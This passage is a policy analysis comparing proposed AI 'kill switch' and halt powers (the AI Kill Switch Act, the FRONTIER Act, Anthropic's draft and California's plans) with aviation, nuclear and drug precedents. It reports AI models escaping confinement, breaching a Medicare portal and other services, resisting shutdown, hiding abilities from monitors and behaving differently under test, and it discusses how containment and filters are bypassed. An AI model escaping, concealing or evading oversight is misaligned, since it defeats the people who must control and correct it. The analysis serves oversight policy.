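| Review after the fact | A licence application or a lawsuit | Weak |
| Conditions for release | None in the letter, and private negotiation afterwards | Poor |

The instrument worked better than the other parts, and both models were offline less than five hours after the letter arrived because one company controlled access to them. By contrast, the FAA has to reach every operator of an aircraft type, and a drug recall has to reach every pharmacy. This advantage disappears if a developer has published a model's weights, since anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model. The export regulations also exempt software that is already widely available.

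The weak review matters more because the instrument can be used so quickly. The June letter was not subject to anything like the NTSB's five-day review of emergency orders or the 30-day limit on stop orders under the surface mining law. It remained in force until BIS chose to replace it, and it set no deadline for reconsideration.

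## Proposed AI halt powers compared with the older ones

The Commerce Department used an export rule against Anthropic in June 2026 because no statute let an American agency halt an AI model. By mid-November there were at least five proposals for such a power. Two are bills in the U.S. House, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Anthropic is circulating a draft bill, described in The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published recommendations on 18 November, and three House members released an outline of a SAFE AI Act the next day.

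The table gives the FRONTIER Act's terms as its sponsors published them in July. A dash marks a detail that announcements and press reports don't specify.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | SAFE AI Act | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders the halt | The homeland security secretary | The commerce secretary | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | — | The state |
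| Trigger | An incident: at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, resistance to shutdown, concealment, or loss of control | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Imminent threat on a similar scale | "Serious and immediate danger" | An emergency |
| Evidence | The secretary's determination that an incident has occurred | A preliminary determination, then a written finding | Enough to persuade the judge | — | — |
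| Time limit | None | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | — | — | — |
| Review | Petition within 48 hours, answer within five days, then a court | Hearing decided within 30 days, then a court | The judge decides beforehand | — | — |
| Internal use | Unclear | Covered | Covered | — | — |

None of the five proposed powers was law in mid-November. The FRONTIER Act has six sponsors, three from each party, and has gone to committee, according to BillTrack50. One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Senators' talks on a separate bill had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The SAFE AI Act's sponsors are still asking experts for advice on its text. California may move first, since Governor-elect Xavier Becerra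 has promised quick action on legislation in January (Newsroom America, 2026, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*).

### After an incident or before one

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped their confinement (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The secretary could act only after an incident "has occurred", but most of the incidents listed in the bill need not hurt anyone. They include a system interfering with an instruction to shut down, hiding an ability from a monitoring mechanism, or pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, the last of these could cover a coding agent that rewrites a file its user told it to leave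 alone. The main protection against a shutdown over something so small is the requirement that the secretary's response be proportionate.

The FRONTIER Act allows a halt before any harm occurs, but the danger must be much larger than the older powers require. It must also come from a model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

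The Kill Switch Act probably would not have supported an order against Anthropic's Fable model in June, because nobody had shown by then that the model had disobeyed its developer or hurt anyone. The FRONTIER Act would have supported one only if the gap in Fable's safeguards created an imminent risk of a billion-dollar attack, and the published evidence falls well short of showing that.

The OpenAI agent's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal would be a stronger case under the Kill Switch Act because it would count as a loss of control. But the bill covers companies that offer their technology to others, and it is unclear whether an order could apply to a model that such a company uses only internally. The FRONTIER Act clearly covers internal use, but the commerce secretary would struggle to use a minor breach of a statistics portal as evidence of an imminent risk of 50 deaths.

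*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, similarly complains that developers would have to report several kinds of harmless incident within 72 hours, but the government could act only on large dangers. The complaint is partly right. Because the bill's test is risk, the secretary could use a harmless escape as evidence that a worse one is coming, but would need some reason to expect the next one to be catastrophic.

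The single-incident requirement leaves a larger gap. It suits aircraft and reactors, where one accident can kill many people. But the diabetes drug phenformin killed patients one at a time, so a similar rule for drugs would have prevented its suspension in 1977, however many died. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would likewise not cover a model that gave dangerous medical advice to thousands of separate users.

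The Kill Switch Act has a different gap, because it excludes incidents during structured testing. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped testing environments. A model that leaves its test and enters someone else's computer should surely count as an incident, but a developer could argue that the test was still running. Congress could settle this by excluding only what happens inside the test environment.

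### Time limits and review

Neither House bill requires developers to get approval before releasing a model, so there would be no licence for the government to suspend. The government would itself have to justify a halt, as the FDA does when it orders a food recall.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could start with a provisional order, which binds as soon as the developer receives it. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days to decide the outcome. At the hearing the government must show "adequate evidence", the phrase the NRC uses for its immediately effective orders. A final order requires a written finding, lasts 90 days and can continue only if the secretary makes a new finding based on current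 facts.

The bill improves on the June order in several ways. Every order must state its basis, the dangerous circumstances and the criteria for lifting it. If the developer could fix the danger, the order must describe how. The secretary has 14 days to answer a request to lift an order. An order can also cover only certain users, purposes or means of access instead of stopping everyone.

The bill's weakest point is its review of provisional orders. The secretary who issued the order also decides the hearing, or appoints the officer who conducts it, and courts cannot review the order until it becomes final, except on constitutional grounds. The June halt lasted 18 days, but a similar one under this bill could last 45 days without any outsider judging the evidence. When the FAA declares an emergency, the NTSB must rule within five days on whether it is real.

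The Kill Switch Act lets companies go to court sooner but never requires the government to reconsider. If the secretary doesn't answer a company's petition within five days, the petition fails and the order stays in force. Under the surface mining law, stop orders lapse if officials do nothing. That is a better rule, particularly when the evidence for an order may be weak.

Anthropic's draft requires a judge's approval before a model is suspended. The Commerce Department would ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington to suspend the model, and no other part of the government could suspend it on its own. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours, but the department would need a case ready for court, perhaps on the first afternoon, when officials usually know least. A compromise would let the commerce secretary halt a model for a few days and require a judge's approval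 to extend the halt.

The FRONTIER Act would also make its procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would block some restrictions like the one in June, but it might not have blocked that one, because the Commerce Department's letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models. A future administration could again say that it was controlling exports, not preventing a catastrophe.

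The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the bill's limits on state law are aimed at measures such as California's. These limits would probably block much of the independent testing and incident reporting that Newsom wants. They do not mention state shutdown orders, and the clause on exclusive procedure binds only federal officials, so California might keep the power to halt a model but lose much of the information it would need to use that power well. The SAFE AI Act would instead set a minimum that states could exceed, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) from Rep. Sara Jacobs' office.

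### Amodei's comparison with aviation

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for testing frontier models roughly the way regulators test aircraft. The approach is appealing because a manufacturer has to produce evidence of safety before an aircraft carries passengers, and the FAA can ground the design if that evidence turns out to be wrong.

Anthropic's draft would give the government much less power than that. Developers could hire evaluators from a Commerce Department registry, as long as the payment did not depend on the results, and an evaluator who found an imminent threat would have to report it within 72 hours. But the government could block a release only by showing a judge that the model was an imminent and catastrophic threat. The FAA can refuse to certify an airliner if the manufacturer has not shown that it meets the rules, and can ground one without going to a judge.

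Critics can suspect Anthropic of self-interest. The News International points out that the draft's thresholds are high and that its author is one of the companies it would regulate. Anthropic also lost two models because of a letter in June, which gives it an obvious reason to want a judge involved in halt orders. But the FRONTIER Act uses the same figures, and California's existing law has a similar clause, so Anthropic did not invent a high threshold for its own benefit. Involving a judge is also a reasonable response to what happened in June, whoever proposes it.

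Another objection is that officials would use the power arbitrarily. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the United States has enormous power over frontier models but no coherent standard for using it. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) similarly write in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it is unclear who would use the proposed kill switches, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. This is a better argument for a detailed statute than for having none, since the lack of a statute did not prevent the June order.

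Some opponents think the switch itself is the danger. A July 2026 opinion article is headlined *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026). A control that can stop a service used by hospitals and power companies would certainly attract attackers. The added risk depends on who holds it. Under the Kill Switch Act, the company would carry out a government order using its own controls. Anthropic already had such controls in June.

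A central control would be much riskier. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) mentions a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for chips that would run only with a valid authorisation. Anyone who seized or disrupted the authorisation system might be able to stop many services at once. The chips could help stop a developer that ignored an order, but that problem is rare, and the authorisation system would be a permanent risk.

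### What counts as the same type of model

The FAA's 2019 order named the Boeing 737-8 and 737-9, so it was clear which aircraft had to be grounded. The names of AI models are a poor guide to what the models have in common. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, were the same underlying model with different safeguards.

The FRONTIER Act tries to define which models a halt order would cover. An order against one model would also cover any version made by changing its weights, for example by training it further, compressing it or merging it with another model. It would also cover later models trained largely on the halted model's outputs, weights or internal calculations. Whether these are the right models to stop depends on where the fault is.

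| Where the fault is | Which models probably share it | Would an order against one model cover the others? |
|---|---|---|
| A safeguard added to the model | Products with that safeguard | Only if they have the same weights |
| The weights | Copies and modified versions | Yes |
| Outputs used to train other models | Models trained on those outputs | Only if developed after the order |
| The training data or method | Models trained the same way | Not unless the secretary names them |

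A fault in the training method is the hardest to trace. If a developer accidentally rewards its models for hiding mistakes, every model trained this way may have learned to hide them, even if the models share no weights. The closest precedent is from 1979, when the NRC shut down five reactors because their engineers had used the same faulty software. The NRC could identify those reactors because the engineering firm knew where it had used the code. An AI regulator would need similar records of which data and methods went into each model.

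The FRONTIER Act's definition could also bring harmless models under a halt order. If a company used a halted model's answers to train a small program that sorts customer complaints, the order might cover that program even though it had inherited no dangerous ability. An order can make exceptions, but someone would have to think of them in time.

AI models can be checked much faster than aircraft once a test for the fault exists. Inspecting the pylons of 138 DC-10s required mechanics and hangars and took weeks, whereas a developer can run a test on every related model, often within a day. A provisional order could therefore cover all the related models at first and release each one that passes. This works only if the test is good at finding the fault, and a pass is less informative than a fail.

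### Evidence without crashes

FAA staff could estimate the 737 MAX's risk in crashes per flight because airlines count flights and crashes are hard to hide. For AI, the nearest equivalent is the number of serious incidents per million agent runs. Companies have the data to count these incidents, but they can miss one for weeks, as OpenAI did with the Medicare breach, and they may classify incidents differently from one another.

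Near misses are more common than disasters and can reveal a fault earlier. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) uses the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face as its main example. The models were loose on the internet for four days and used exposed logins to get into at least four services. Nobody died, but the case showed that the models could leave their confinement and that the company might not notice. It is less useful for estimating how often models will escape or how much damage the next escape would do.

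Tests before release can supply more data, but detecting rare failures takes a great many runs. If a model completes 10,000 test runs without trying to escape, the true rate of attempts could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the 95 percent confidence level. At a million runs a day, that would allow up to 300 attempts daily. The estimate also assumes that the tests resemble real use. A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, a problem that does not arise when testing an aircraft's wing.

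Misuse does not have a stable failure rate, because once someone publishes a way past a safeguard, thousands of people can use it the same day. Officials therefore need to know how much a model helps an attacker beyond what is already available. They can measure this by giving two comparable groups the same task, one with the model and one without, or by trying the same requests on existing models, as Anthropic did in June.

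The FRONTIER Act is unclear about whether a model's help should be compared with what other AI models already offer. It excludes information that people can get in similar form from public sources, but doesn't count other AI models as such sources. A separate clause requires that a model's help with a weapon be "not publicly available", and a developer could argue that a rival's model already offers the same help. The drafters should decide whether other models count. If they do, every developer can point to the others and no model will ever be judged dangerous, but halting only one of several equally capable models would do little good.

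Another problem is who decides which tests are sound. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the severe-risk evaluations and outside audits in an OpenAI blueprint for federal rules rely on methods that do not yet exist. The FRONTIER Act requires the commerce secretary to apply any relevant methods the secretary has published before making a final finding. But it does not require the secretary to publish any, and a secretary who wants more discretion has some reason not to. A deadline for publishing test methods, even provisional ones, would give developers advance notice and give courts a standard for reviewing the secretary's findings.

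### What a verified fix would be

The easiest AI fault to fix is a gap in a separate safeguard, because the developer can add a filter without changing the model. Anthropic did this in June with a filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. That rate is less reassuring if an attacker can try many times. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Suspending accounts after a few blocked attempts would greatly reduce that risk, so a regulator should test the filter and the account controls together.

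Testers should also invent new attacks, since a filter trained on known examples may miss others. Before the 737 MAX returned to service, regulators tested its new procedures with airline crews of varied experience. The equivalent for an AI safeguard is to have skilled outsiders attack it for a fixed time without knowing how it works. They cannot prove that no gap remains, so an order should specify how much unsuccessful effort is enough for the safeguard to pass.

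Faults in the weights are harder to repair. Further training may remove a dangerous behaviour, or may only stop it from appearing under test conditions. The training can also change other behaviours, so the developer has to repeat much of the earlier testing. An engineer who replaces a cracked pylon can examine the old part under a microscope, but researchers cannot yet examine a model's weights and reliably confirm that a particular behaviour has gone.

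Containment may be more practical. Boeing returned the 787 to service with a steel box around its battery before anyone had fully explained the fires. A developer could similarly cut an agent off from the internet, or give it access only to the files its task requires. Subramanyam wants containment rules in the FRONTIER Act, and California would require developers to have verified containment protocols. The comparison with the battery is imperfect because an agent, unlike a fire, may look for another way out when it finds one blocked. Its containment therefore needs testing against the most capable model the developer intends to put inside.

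### Earlier versions as a fallback

The Kill Switch Act would require the government to consider whether companies must be able to move users to a backup system or an earlier version. This is sensible, and none of the other proposals is known to include it.

The earlier version must be free of the fault, as the A320's older software had to be. An older model may be safer, because greater ability is often the source of the danger. But it may have weaker safeguards, or share the fault if the developer trained both models in the same way. Before sending millions of users to the older model, the regulator should give it the test that the new one failed.

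Capacity should be less of a problem than it was with infant formula, because halting a model frees the chips that were running it. But customers' software may depend on the newer model, and a hospital should find this out before an emergency. Developers could name a fallback for each major model and let customers practice switching to it.

### What a shutdown leaves running

When a company stops a hosted model, every agent that relies on it stops getting answers, but programs those agents have already written or installed keep running, and passwords they have created still work. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells Agent Kill Switch, which addresses part of this problem. According to Axios, an operator can halt one request, session or agent, or a whole company's account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. It cannot block credentials that nobody knows the agent has.

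A sudden stop can do damage too. In its 2019 grounding, the FAA let aircraft already in the air finish their flights. An AI agent halfway through moving a company's records may likewise need a few minutes to finish or undo the work, unless the agent itself is the danger. The FRONTIER Act would require each order to include a timeline for compliance, which could allow for this.

The Kill Switch Act would require the company to preserve the model's weights and operating records, as investigators preserve the wreckage and flight recorders after a crash. The FRONTIER Act's emergency section doesn't require this but should, because without the records nobody could establish what went wrong or check the repair. The preserved weights would still need guarding, since anyone who stole them could restart the model elsewhere.

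An order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and others who knowingly act with them, which might include a cloud company hosting the model. It would not bind an unaffiliated person running a downloaded copy, or a foreign company that had trained its own model on the model's answers. For a model with published weights, the last good opportunity for a halt is before publication, when the government would have only test results as evidence.
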